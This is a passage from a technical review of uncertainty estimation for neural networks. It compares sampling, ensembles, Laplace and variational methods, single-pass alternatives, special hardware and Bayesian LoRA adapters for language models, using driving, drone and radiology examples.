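Recent work favours no single method, and the choice depends largely on the size of the network. For small networks, the case for sampling has grown stronger. In regression tests by Kobialka and colleagues, sampling had the best average predictive density on all four datasets, although results varied a good deal between data splits. On the concrete-strength dataset, it scored 0.04, against −0.51 for a ten-member ensemble, −1.00 for mean-field inference and −1.13 for last-layer Laplace. Running more than 10 to 20 chains added little. With 1,000 samples per chain, however, even ten chains require 10,000 forward passes per prediction, which is practical for a network with 700 weights but not for one with 10 million.

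Deep ensembles are the usual standard of comparison for larger networks. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* proposes a rival method but still calls ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, objecting only that they need five times the resources. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, also treats ensembles as the more practical option. Klein reduces the resources they need by sharing all layers except the last, and adds a training term that pushes the separate output layers apart.

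Researchers are still developing Gaussian approximations. New Laplace variants continue to appear, as in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), and *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* includes IVON, a 2024 optimiser that makes variational inference practical at larger scale. When engineers already have a trained network and can't practically retrain it, last-layer Laplace is the natural candidate because it adds little overhead at any stage.

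The table's memory figures assume 10 million weights at 4 bytes each, and its numbers of passes come from the experiments above. Single-pass methods that don't approximate a posterior over the weights appear in the discussion of speed instead.

| Method | Training cost | Storage | Passes per prediction | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Over 60 million passes through the data in the largest test | 29 GB for 720 samples, if it could run at this size | 720 | Little in principle; infeasible for large networks |
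| Mean-field variational inference | About one training run, with noisier steps | 80 MB | 50–100 | Correlations between weights; other peaks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training run | 40 MB | 20–50 | Spread depends on a hand-picked dropout rate |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | One training run plus a curvature estimate | About 120 MB | One with a formula, or one per sample | Correlations between layers; other peaks |
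| Laplace, last layer only | One training run plus a small curvature estimate | About 44 MB | One, with a formula or a resampled last layer | All uncertainty in the earlier layers |
| SWAG | One training run plus about a quarter | 880 MB with 20 deviations | 25–30 | Other peaks; spread depends on the learning rate |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five training runs | 200 MB | 5 | Uncertainty around each solution; no guarantee of approaching the posterior |

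## How long does an estimate take, and what hardware does it need?

Most methods in the table above need between 5 and 100 forward passes for each prediction. If the passes run one after another, an estimate takes roughly that many times as long as a single pass. To get estimates faster, engineers can draw fewer samples, replace sampling with a single, more complicated pass, or use chips that compute each sample quickly.

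### What too few samples miss

In the pedestrian example, the car brakes because one of ten samples gives a warning. If each sample from the posterior has a 10% chance of giving that warning, ten new samples will all miss it about 35% of the time, so the decision can change when the computer repeats the calculation on the same image. Getting the chance of a miss below 1% takes 44 samples in this case, or 459 if each sample has only a 1% chance of giving the warning.

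A video camera gives the car more chances to get the warning. If the computer draws ten new settings of the weights for every frame, and the same settings would give the warning each time, the chance of no warning in three frames is about 4%. Extra frames don't help if engineers drew the ten settings once and stored them, because an unlucky draw then leaves out the settings that give the warning on every frame.

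Experiments often use around 30 passes. For Monte Carlo dropout on medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found diminishing returns beyond 20 to 30 passes. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) found that the aleatoric term was stable with few samples, while the epistemic term needed more, especially on unfamiliar images. They place 30 at the low end of the useful range. Both findings describe averages over many images. With 30 samples, a method can do well on average and still have a 74% chance of missing a warning that comes from 1% of the posterior's weight.

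### Stopping once the answer is clear

A fixed number of samples wastes time on easy images and may be too small for hard ones. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) proposes drawing samples until the result is certain enough for the decision.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recomputes it after every sample, and stops at the first convenient moment, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because every look is another chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid under repeated checking. If $\mu$ is the vector of class probabilities averaged over the whole approximate posterior, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the region computed from the first $t$ samples, then

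$$P\big(\mu \in \mathcal{C}_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The intervals come from an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value of the average, a gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, so the method can rule out any value for which the gambler reaches that amount. Denoodt and Hess use a version for several classes and tighten the intervals by never letting them widen and by using the fact that the class probabilities add up to one. For example, if the upper bounds for two of three classes are 0.2 and 0.1, the third class must have a probability of at least 0.7.

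The stopping rule depends on the decision. Write $L_c$ and $U_c$ for the lower and upper bounds on class $c$. To name the most likely class, sampling stops when the leading class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. To report all the probabilities to within $\varepsilon$, it stops when no estimate is more than $\varepsilon$ from either of its bounds. To decide whether any class has a probability of at least $q$, it stops when

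$$\max_c L_c \ge q \quad\text{or}\quad \max_c U_c < q.$$

In each case the decision is correct whenever the bounds hold, which they do with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If sampling reaches a preset cap first, the system abstains or gives its best answer without a guarantee.

Denoodt and Hess tested only the rule for naming a class. They first simulated 500 inputs with three classes. About two thirds were easy, with the most likely class at a probability of 0.75. The rest were near ties, with the top two classes at 0.46 and 0.44. One easy input needed 13 samples, while about a fifth of all inputs were still unresolved at the cap of 400 samples.

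The next test used 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. The approximation was a diagonal Laplace fit over all the weights, so every sample needed a full forward pass. The reference was the average of 1,000 separate samples. The times below are means on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and the distances are how far a car travels in those times at 100 km/h.

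| Samples per image | Mean time | Distance | Same class as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.125 s | 3.5 m | 98.4% |
| 136 | 0.566 s | 15.7 m | 99.8% |
| 200 | 0.813 s | 22.6 m | 99.8% |
| Adaptive (48.6 on average) | 0.253 s | 7.0 m | 99.8% |

Matching the adaptive rule's agreement with the reference took at least 136 samples per image when the number was fixed, and this took 2.24 times as long. The adaptive rule's time includes 0.055 seconds for computing the bounds, even though the program checked them at only eight points between 16 and 200 samples. The rule resolved 89.9% of the images within the cap of 200 samples, and every resolved answer agreed with the reference. Using a fixed 30 samples took half as long as the adaptive rule, but the resulting class differed from the reference on 14 more images out of 1,000.

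The guarantee covers only sampling error, meaning that the chosen class is probably the one that an unlimited number of samples would have chosen. The original network was right on about 79% of test images, and drawing more samples will not correct an answer that is wrong under the whole approximate posterior.

A braking decision needs the threshold rule, which could take far longer. Suppose every sample so far gives a pedestrian almost no probability. The average could still be 0.001 if one setting in a thousand gave a pedestrian a probability of 1. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples, or about 12 seconds at the A100's rate of about 4 milliseconds per sample. Engineers could use fewer samples only by assuming more about them, such as an upper limit on any one sample's probability. Adaptive sampling works well for choosing between common classes but does little to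 rule out rare dangers.

### Deadlines and averages

Adaptive sampling reduces the mean time per image, but a deadline applies to every image, so the longest time matters more. In the CIFAR-100 test, a tenth of the images stayed unresolved and used about 42% of all the samples. Each of these images took all 200 samples plus the checks, and therefore longer than the 0.813 seconds of the fixed scheme.

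Ambiguous images take longer. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van is likely to take longer than an empty road, even though the car may have to brake and so needs that estimate sooner. Some of the extra time is also spent on close calls that don't affect safety, such as whether an object is a tree or a street lamp.

Engineers can limit the worst-case time by setting the sample cap to fit the deadline. At about 4 milliseconds per sample, a deadline of 100 milliseconds allows 24 samples. The car can treat an unresolved image as a reason to slow down, but it will slow down unnecessarily more often than with a cap of 200, because fewer images resolve within 24 samples.

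The same number of passes can take a different amount of time on each run. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that caches, pipelines and memory hierarchies make execution times vary, often with a long tail of rare slow runs. A tight upper bound on execution time is hard to find, and a cautious one wastes capacity on cases that almost never occur. They prefer to let a system miss some deadlines and calculate how far the misses push it off its intended path. A timing requirement can then specify that at least $m$ of every $k$ consecutive runs finish on time, or limit the number of misses in a row.

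This approach works poorly with adaptive sampling if misses cluster. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so one half-hidden pedestrian could cause a long run of misses. If a tenth of frames missed the deadline independently, only about one in a thousand sequences of three frames would be all misses. The effect of a miss also depends on the fallback. Xu and colleagues describe a common policy of repeating the last command after a miss, so if that command was to drive on, the car keeps driving.

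In the A100 test, the time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of samples, as one would expect if they ran one after another. But samples don't depend on each other, so enough hardware could run 30 at once in little more than the time for one. The worst case would then take about as long as the average, and stopping early would save energy but hardly any time. According to Xu and colleagues, graphics chips work most efficiently on large batches, whereas real-time systems usually need an answer for one input. Running 30 samples of a single image in parallel would give the chip a batch of 30.

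Running samples in parallel doesn't reduce the total work, and it can require more memory. If each sample has its own weights, 30 samples of a network with 10 million weights take up 1.2 gigabytes. Monte Carlo dropout avoids this because all its samples share one set of weights.

### One pass that carries means and variances

Sampling estimates the mean and variance of a network's output. Moment propagation tries to calculate them directly. Each unit passes on a mean and a variance instead of a single value, and each layer has a formula for updating both. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023), in *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks*, apply this to dropout. If a unit has mean $E$ and variance $V$, switching it off with probability $p$ gives

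$$E' = (1-p)\,E, \qquad V' = (1-p)\,V + p(1-p)\,E^2.$$

The output of a layer with weights $w_j$ then has mean $\sum_j w_j E_j$ and variance $\sum_j w_j^2 V_j$. Suppose 100 units each have a value of 0.1 and the dropout rate is 0.1. Their sum has a mean of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the computer gets both numbers without sampling. The method works on any network already trained with ordinary dropout.

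Adding variances is correct only if the units vary independently, and small correlations can add up. If 100 units each have a variance of 0.01 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the true standard deviation of their sum is 3.3 times the formula's result. Brach and colleagues argue that dropout keeps correlations small in deeper layers. Their results support this for a small network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. One pass reached 74.6% accuracy, against 74.7% for 50 dropout samples and 71.7% for the network with dropout switched off. The entropies from one pass and from sampling correlated at 0.98 on familiar classes and 0.97 on classes left out of training.

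On regression problems, Brach and colleagues report that their single-pass method takes 0.04 or 0.05 seconds, compared with 2 to 31 seconds for sampling. But the sampling used 10,000 passes, far more than anyone would use in a car. In their image test, about 20 samples matched the single pass at detecting unfamiliar classes, and about 30 did slightly better. The realistic speedup is therefore less than twentyfold, because a pass that propagates variances takes more computation than an ordinary one.

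The Probabilistic Forward Pass (PFP), which Klein and colleagues adapted for small processors, does the same for mean-field variational inference. Here the weights vary as well as the units. For a weight with mean $\mu_w$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and an input with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the product has

$$\mu = \mu_w \mu_x, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_w^2\mu_x^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2.$$

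The PFP treats every unit's output as a bell curve, which describes the output of a ReLU poorly. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half the outputs are exactly zero and none are negative. The bell curve with the same mean and variance as these outputs puts about a quarter of its probability below zero.

Training a network directly with this approximation worked badly on the larger tests. Klein and colleagues therefore trained by ordinary variational inference, copied over the means and variances, multiplied all the variances by one factor, and trained briefly again. They chose the factor by how well the network detected unfamiliar images. This requires examples of unfamiliar images, which may be quite different from the ones a car meets.

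The largest reported speed-up, 3,900 times, comes from a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units, classifying one tiny image at a time. For a ResNet-18 processing 100 images at once on the same processor, the speed-up was 2.2 times. The comparison also favours the PFP because its code was compiled and tuned for the processor, while the sampling code ran in Pyro, a general-purpose research library. Klein and colleagues also timed ordinary networks in tuned code, which allows a fairer estimate of the speed-up. The table gives times for one image on an ARM Cortex-A72, a processor for small devices. The third column multiplies the second by 30 and leaves out the time for drawing random weights.

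| Network | One ordinary pass | Thirty ordinary passes | PFP | Thirty samples in Pyro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.094 ms | 2.8 ms | 0.152 ms | 598 ms |
| LeNet-5 (small image classifier) | 0.242 ms | 7.3 ms | 1.38 ms | 744 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 35 ms | 1,050 ms | 763 ms | 29,075 ms |

By this estimate, the PFP is about 18 times as fast as sampling on the smallest network but only 1.4 times as fast on ResNet-18. On the newer Cortex-A76, it is about 2.5 times as fast on ResNet-18 and takes 0.158 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 4.4 metres. The advantage is smaller on ResNet-18 because the PFP takes about 22 times as long as an ordinary pass on that network, compared with 1.6 times on the smallest one (both on the Cortex-A72). Klein and colleagues attribute the extra time to more complex calculations and twice as many parameters and activations.

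On CIFAR-10, the PFP was almost as accurate as the sampled network (91.2% against 91.5%) and better at detecting unfamiliar images. On CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same number of classes, its accuracy was 63.9%, against 81.5% for the sampled network. Klein and colleagues suggest that the bell-curve assumption may be inadequate for more complex predictions. They didn't test the method on ImageNet because training the variational network it starts from would have taken too much computation.

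Limiting the uncertainty to the last layer saves much more time. In a separate test, the tuned ResNet-18 took 36 milliseconds instead of 1,025 when only that layer was probabilistic. This version kept 92.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but fell to 37.7% on CINIC-10, where the sampled version reached 82.4%. An ensemble of last layers avoids the bell-curve assumption and had the fastest inference of all the approaches tested in Klein's thesis.

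### Measuring distance from the training data

Some single-pass methods look for unfamiliar inputs directly. Like the last-layer Laplace approximation, they can fail if the earlier layers treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which constrains those layers.

SNGP has two parts. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a residual network, where every layer adds a correction to its input, this also limits how much a layer can shrink distances. If each correction stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, then after $n$ layers the features $h(x)$ satisfy

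$$(1-c)^n\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)^n\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The second part replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance is small near the training examples and grows with distance from them. A formula then uses the variance to soften the class probabilities, much as in the Laplace approximation, so each estimate needs only one pass through the network. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the uncertainty of a 12-layer SNGP network looked similar to an exact Gaussian process's.

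Gillis and Trappenberg say SNGP matches a deep ensemble's calibration and its detection of unfamiliar inputs, and takes little more time than a single pass. It doesn't capture disagreement between solutions, because it uses only one network. The mathematical guarantee that the network preserves distances is also weak for deep networks. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the network may shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it to 58 times that size.

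A bigger problem is that the distance between two images doesn't measure how much their meanings differ. A change in the light alters almost every pixel in an image of an empty road, while a distant pedestrian in dark clothing alters only a few.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues, uses similar distance-preserving layers but leaves the output layer unchanged. After training, engineers fit one bell curve per class to the network's internal features. An input counts as unfamiliar if its features fall where all the curves are low, and the ordinary softmax entropy measures the aleatoric part. The method is easy to add and fast to run. But it gives a score for unfamiliarity, while the braking rule requires a probability that a pedestrian is present, so engineers would have to decide separately what score should make the car brake.

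### Evidential networks

Evidential networks go further and train one network to output its own uncertainty. A classifier normally outputs one probability per class. An evidential classifier outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the average probability and its variance are

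$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{S+1}.$$

With two classes, outputs of (5, 5) and (500, 500) both give each class a probability of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.15 for the first and 0.016 for the second, and users of these methods interpret a larger standard deviation as greater epistemic uncertainty. The extra computation at runtime is negligible.

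But training does little to make the spread accurate. A typical objective averages the loss over all possible sets of class probabilities, weighted by the Dirichlet distribution. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the objective is lowest when all the weight is on the single set of probabilities with the lowest loss. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites earlier proofs that such losses lead to a distribution concentrated at one point. The spread then vanishes regardless of how many examples the network has seen.

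In practice, a penalty for overly narrow distributions, often combined with stopping the training early, prevents the collapse. But the spread then depends partly on the strength of the penalty and the length of training. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the epistemic uncertainty learned by existing methods doesn't vanish even with infinite data, though by definition it should. They conclude that when evidential networks perform well on practical tasks, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. Adding uncertainty about the model itself can improve the estimates, but it brings back some of the computation that the method was meant to avoid. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, concluded that the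 numbers are meaningful relative to each other but not on an absolute scale.

Defenders of evidential learning accept much of this. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* uses the method, citing the view that it is a useful heuristic and not an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. A heuristic is reasonable for ranking inputs, such as choosing which tenth of a day's scans a doctor should check first, but it is a poor basis for a fixed threshold that has to mean the same thing when a car is on a new road.

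### Small processors and special chips

The available hardware often rules out a method regardless of its speed. *TCUQ* (2025) tests methods on microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside sensors and appliances. It marks any method that doesn't fit in the chip's memory as "OOM" (out of memory) and gives no running time for it. Its own method needs one pass through the network and estimates uncertainty from how consistent the network's signals are over a short time.

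A larger system could send the work to a data centre. Xu and colleagues describe running a neural network's first layers on board and the rest remotely, but warn that variable connection delays can undermine real-time guarantees. Remote processing also requires a connection, which a rescue drone may not have.

Chips with reconfigurable circuits, called FPGAs, can make sampling practical on the device itself. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (2024) reports latencies between 15.4 and 18.7 milliseconds for ResNets with dropout on one of these chips. The design used 82% of one type of on-chip memory. Replacing ordinary dropout with a version that uses a fixed set of masks cut the calibration error from 7.4% to 3.6%, with almost the same accuracy and the same latency of 15.4 milliseconds.

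*A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip design for search-and-rescue drones, which waste battery power whenever they descend to check a false detection. The chip stores weights in ferroelectric transistors (FeFETs), which keep their state without power, and multiplies by those weights inside the memory. Each random weight has a fixed mean and a random part. The chip processes the mean once per image and the random part once per sample.

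The random numbers come from groups of 16 transistors, each group set once to a random pattern. For every sample, the chip switches on 8 of the 16 and adds up their currents. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8, and the totals roughly follow a bell curve. Rewriting the transistors for each sample would be simpler, but even on a generous estimate of their endurance, they would wear out within 30 hours of continuous use. Generating a random number takes 640 attojoules, about 1/560 of the energy used by the best earlier design. Random numbers account for only 0.4% of the energy of a full operation, while converting analogue signals to digital takes 99%, so generating random numbers more efficiently would save almost no energy.

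Enciso and colleagues estimate that a small object detector would take 13.8 milliseconds per image, or 72 images per second. A car at 100 km/h would travel 38 centimetres in that time. Only the detector's last layer is Bayesian, and the chip samples it 20 times. The estimate excludes softmax and self-attention operations, which would run on a separate processor. They extrapolated it from measured transistors and circuit simulations, since nobody has yet timed a complete chip or tested one in flight. Klein and colleagues measured their timings on real processors, but they used benchmark images and didn't have a vehicle's other software competing for the same processor.

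In the drone study, the Bayesian layer barely changed detection accuracy. It mainly improved the ranking of detections. The area under the risk–coverage curve, where risk is the share of victims missed, fell from 0.305 to 0.225. Calibration error also fell, from 0.055 to 0.024. The study compared the layer only with an ordinary network, so temperature scaling might have achieved some of the calibration improvement without a special chip. Temperature scaling could not have improved the ranking as easily, because it applies the same temperature to every detection.

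Klein describes a more experimental approach that samples in the optical hardware itself, using the natural fluctuations of chaotic light as the source of randomness.

Fast hardware usually also requires a simplified network. Engineers store weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or remove some weights (pruning). Heidelberg University's *Building AI That Knows When Not to Trust Itself* warns that an uncertainty method can lose its reliability after such changes, so engineers need to test the version that will run. Enciso and colleagues did part of this by repeating their tests with the chip's imperfect random numbers. Accuracy and average calibration hardly changed, but the largest calibration error in any group of predictions rose by 9%. The tests did not include the effects of transistor ageing.

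## Can these methods be used on large language models?

The processors and chips above run small networks. A language model with 8 billion weights is too large for most of the approximations even in a data centre. An ensemble of five would need five copies of the model, and a full Laplace covariance would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore mostly use a posterior over only a small set of extra weights, which engineers train when they adapt the model to a particular job.

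### A posterior over the adapter

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Engineers then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}.$$

The rank $r$ is often 8. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 at that rank. Engineers usually adapt only some of the layers. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model of 8 billion parameters by training 4.5 million weights, about one for every 1,800 in the model.

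A Bayesian adapter keeps a distribution over $A$ and $B$ and averages over it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, A, B)\; p(A, B \mid D)\; dA\, dB.$$

Here $D$ is only the fine-tuning data. A full covariance for 4.5 million weights would still take about 80 terabytes, so every method simplifies further. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods designed for adapters.

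Laplace-LoRA starts from a finished adapter with weights $\theta^*$ and fits a bell curve around them, using Kronecker factors. It then treats the network as a linear function of the adapter weights near $\theta^*$, which turns uncertainty about the weights into a bell curve over the raw scores $f(x)$:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\; J \Sigma J^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

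$F$ is the curvature, $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, and $J$ describes how each score changes with each adapter weight. Sampling scores instead of weights avoids running the network again for each sample, but it requires computing $J$ for every input.

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation) applies mean-field variational inference to $A$ and leaves $B$ as an ordinary matrix:

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \varepsilon).$$

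ScalaBL, which Samplawski and others introduced in 2025, moves the randomness into a vector of only $r$ numbers between the two matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \odot \varepsilon)\,A.$$

For the layer with 4,096 inputs, BLoB needs 32,768 widths and ScalaBL needs 8.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) also starts from a finished adapter. It factorises $B$ as $U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^\top$, which separates the adapter into $r$ directions with strengths $s_1, \dots, s_r$. It then adds noise of size $\sigma_q / s_i$ to row $i$ of $V^\top A$. Multiplying by $U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)$ cancels the division, so the noise is equally large in every direction. The only unknown is $\sigma_q$, which all the layers share. A binary search finds the largest $\sigma_q$ that keeps the negative log likelihood on a reference dataset within a small tolerance of its original value. The spread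 therefore depends on the chosen tolerance, much as dropout's spread depends on the dropout rate.

### What the frozen weights hide

All four methods treat $W_0$ as if it were known exactly. Suppose someone could train many base models that fit the pretraining text equally well. The variance of a prediction $f$ would then have two parts:

$$\mathbb{V}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{W_0}\big[\mathbb{V}[f \mid W_0]\big] + \mathbb{V}_{W_0}\big[\mathbb{E}[f \mid W_0]\big].$$

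A Bayesian adapter estimates the variance inside the first term, for one value of $W_0$. It leaves out the second term, the disagreement between base models.

For example, a base model may have picked up from old web pages the false claim that two drugs are safe to take together. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on 2,000 questions that don't mention those drugs, ten sampled adapters may well all repeat the error, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look certain.

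In BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB, the random part of the adapter always passes through a fixed $B$, so at rank 8 the noise in a layer's adapter can move its 4,096 outputs in only eight directions. Samplawski and colleagues say that a low-rank posterior still captures uncertainty in the full weight space, which is true in the narrow sense that a random adapter makes $W$ random too.

### Temperature scaling as a rival

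Researchers had mostly tested Bayesian adapters on multiple-choice questions that the base model could already answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy from 91.2% to only 91.8%. Samplawski and colleagues argue that on such data a Bayesian adapter merely calibrates the model, and takes a great deal of computation to do so. They therefore added harder tasks, including one of their own in which the model is given a plot and picks the matching equation from four options. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on that task from 67.3% to 96.6%.

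The experiments used open models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for text and 2 to 8 billion for images. Each sampling method drew ten samples per prediction, and the results are averages over four training runs.

Fine-tuning on little data can make a model's answers more accurate but its probabilities worse. In the Winogrande benchmark, a model fills a blank with one of two options. Fine-tuning on 640 examples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but worsened its negative log likelihood from 1.66 to 2.61. A model that always gave each option a 50% probability would score 0.69.

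Temperature scaling corrects most of this damage with a single pass. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it cut the same model's calibration error from 0.056 to 0.033. BLoB also reached 0.033 and ScalaBL reached 0.026, both with ten passes, while TFB reached 0.041. Negative log likelihood was 0.221 for temperature scaling, 0.217 for BLoB and 0.210 for ScalaBL, so ScalaBL was slightly better than the other two on both measures. On the smallest model, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.209 to 0.056 and BLoB cut it to 0.052.

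Winogrande has training sets of several sizes, so it can be used to test at which sizes a posterior helps. The table gives the negative log likelihood for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Passes per question | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1 | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1, plus computing $J$ | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
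| BLoB | 10 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| TFB | 10 | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 10 | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce, because all the methods perform about equally well with 10,234 examples. This is clearly true in comparison with ordinary LoRA, but less certain in comparison with temperature scaling, which had the best score on the two smallest training sets. BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA overtook it only at 2,558 examples. BLoB did have other advantages at 160 examples, including higher accuracy (73.9% against 71.7%).

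TFB may have done poorly on small datasets because its reference data were the training examples. An overfitted adapter has a very low loss on those examples, so the search may stop at a small amount of noise.

The comparison favours temperature scaling in one respect. Fitting the temperature requires labelled examples, and for Winogrande there were 30,164 of them, while the smallest training set had only 160. Engineers with so little training data would not have that many extra examples. The temperature is a single number, though, so fitting it doesn't require that much data. On three image tasks with only 225 to 355 examples for fitting, temperature scaling still had a lower calibration error than BLoB, ScalaBL or TFB on the 8-billion-parameter model.

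A low calibration error can also hide a failure to learn. With 160 examples and the smallest model, BLoB's calibration error was 0.020, against 0.407 for ordinary LoRA. But BLoB's accuracy on the two-option questions was 50.2%, about the same as guessing, while ordinary LoRA's was 55.5%.

### The price of ten passes

Samplawski and colleagues found all the sampling methods much slower than a single pass, and none significantly faster than the others. Peak memory was almost the same as for ordinary LoRA because the samples ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA, however, was slower than ordinary LoRA even without repeated passes, and its memory use grew so quickly with model size that the researchers consider it hard to scale.

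Zhang and colleagues give timings for an Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip. Answering the 1,267 Winogrande test questions took 104 seconds with ordinary LoRA and 1,058 seconds with BLoB. Training took only 6% longer with BLoB, so nearly all the extra computing time comes after deployment, each time the system answers a question.

### Noisy scans

A posterior should help most when an input is unlike the training data. To test this, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision model on yes-or-no questions about radiology images, then added random noise to the test images. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

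Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA's wrong answers still had low entropy, while those from BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

Selective prediction works in a hospital only if the model's entropy is lower on right answers than on wrong ones. A model with high entropy on every scan would do well on a measure that covers only wrong answers, but a doctor would have to check every scan.

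### Choosing which examples to label

The strongest evidence for the Bayesian methods came from active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues tested the methods on matching plots to equations, starting with ten labelled examples. In each round they trained an adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 randomly chosen unlabelled examples, and added labels for the ten with the highest scores. The Bayesian methods scored examples by epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, while ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling used total entropy.

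All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA improved the negative log likelihood. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by ensembles and TFB. BLoB did no better than Monte Carlo dropout, although it had been among the best at calibration. Samplawski and colleagues suspect Laplace-LoRA failed because there were too few examples to estimate the curvature well.

This is a better outcome than in the naval propulsion experiment, where choosing data by mean-field uncertainty worked worse than choosing it at random. But it doesn't prove that disagreement between adapters picks better examples, because Bayesian adapters also have a better negative log likelihood than ordinary LoRA when both train on the same small dataset, as the Winogrande results show. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL did well because its small random subspace limits overfitting, which affects how the model learns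 from its examples, not how it chooses them. Training each method on random examples as well as its chosen ones would separate the two effects.

The extra computation matters little when choosing which examples to label. Drawing ten samples for each of 1,000 candidates takes 10,000 forward passes per round, or 1,000 passes per label. That would be impractical for every question a user asks, but it is reasonable when each label takes a radiologist several minutes and no one is waiting for an answer. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier, and see more promise for Bayesian adapters in choosing training and test data.

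### Two more favourable results

Two other papers from 2026 report larger gains. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the matrices $A$ and $B$ a small random core, which learned projections expand to full size. The core is a 9 by 9 matrix in most of the paper's tests. A normalising flow, which is a learned and reversible transformation, lets the distribution of the core take shapes other than a bell curve. Training takes 1.23 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and prediction takes 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

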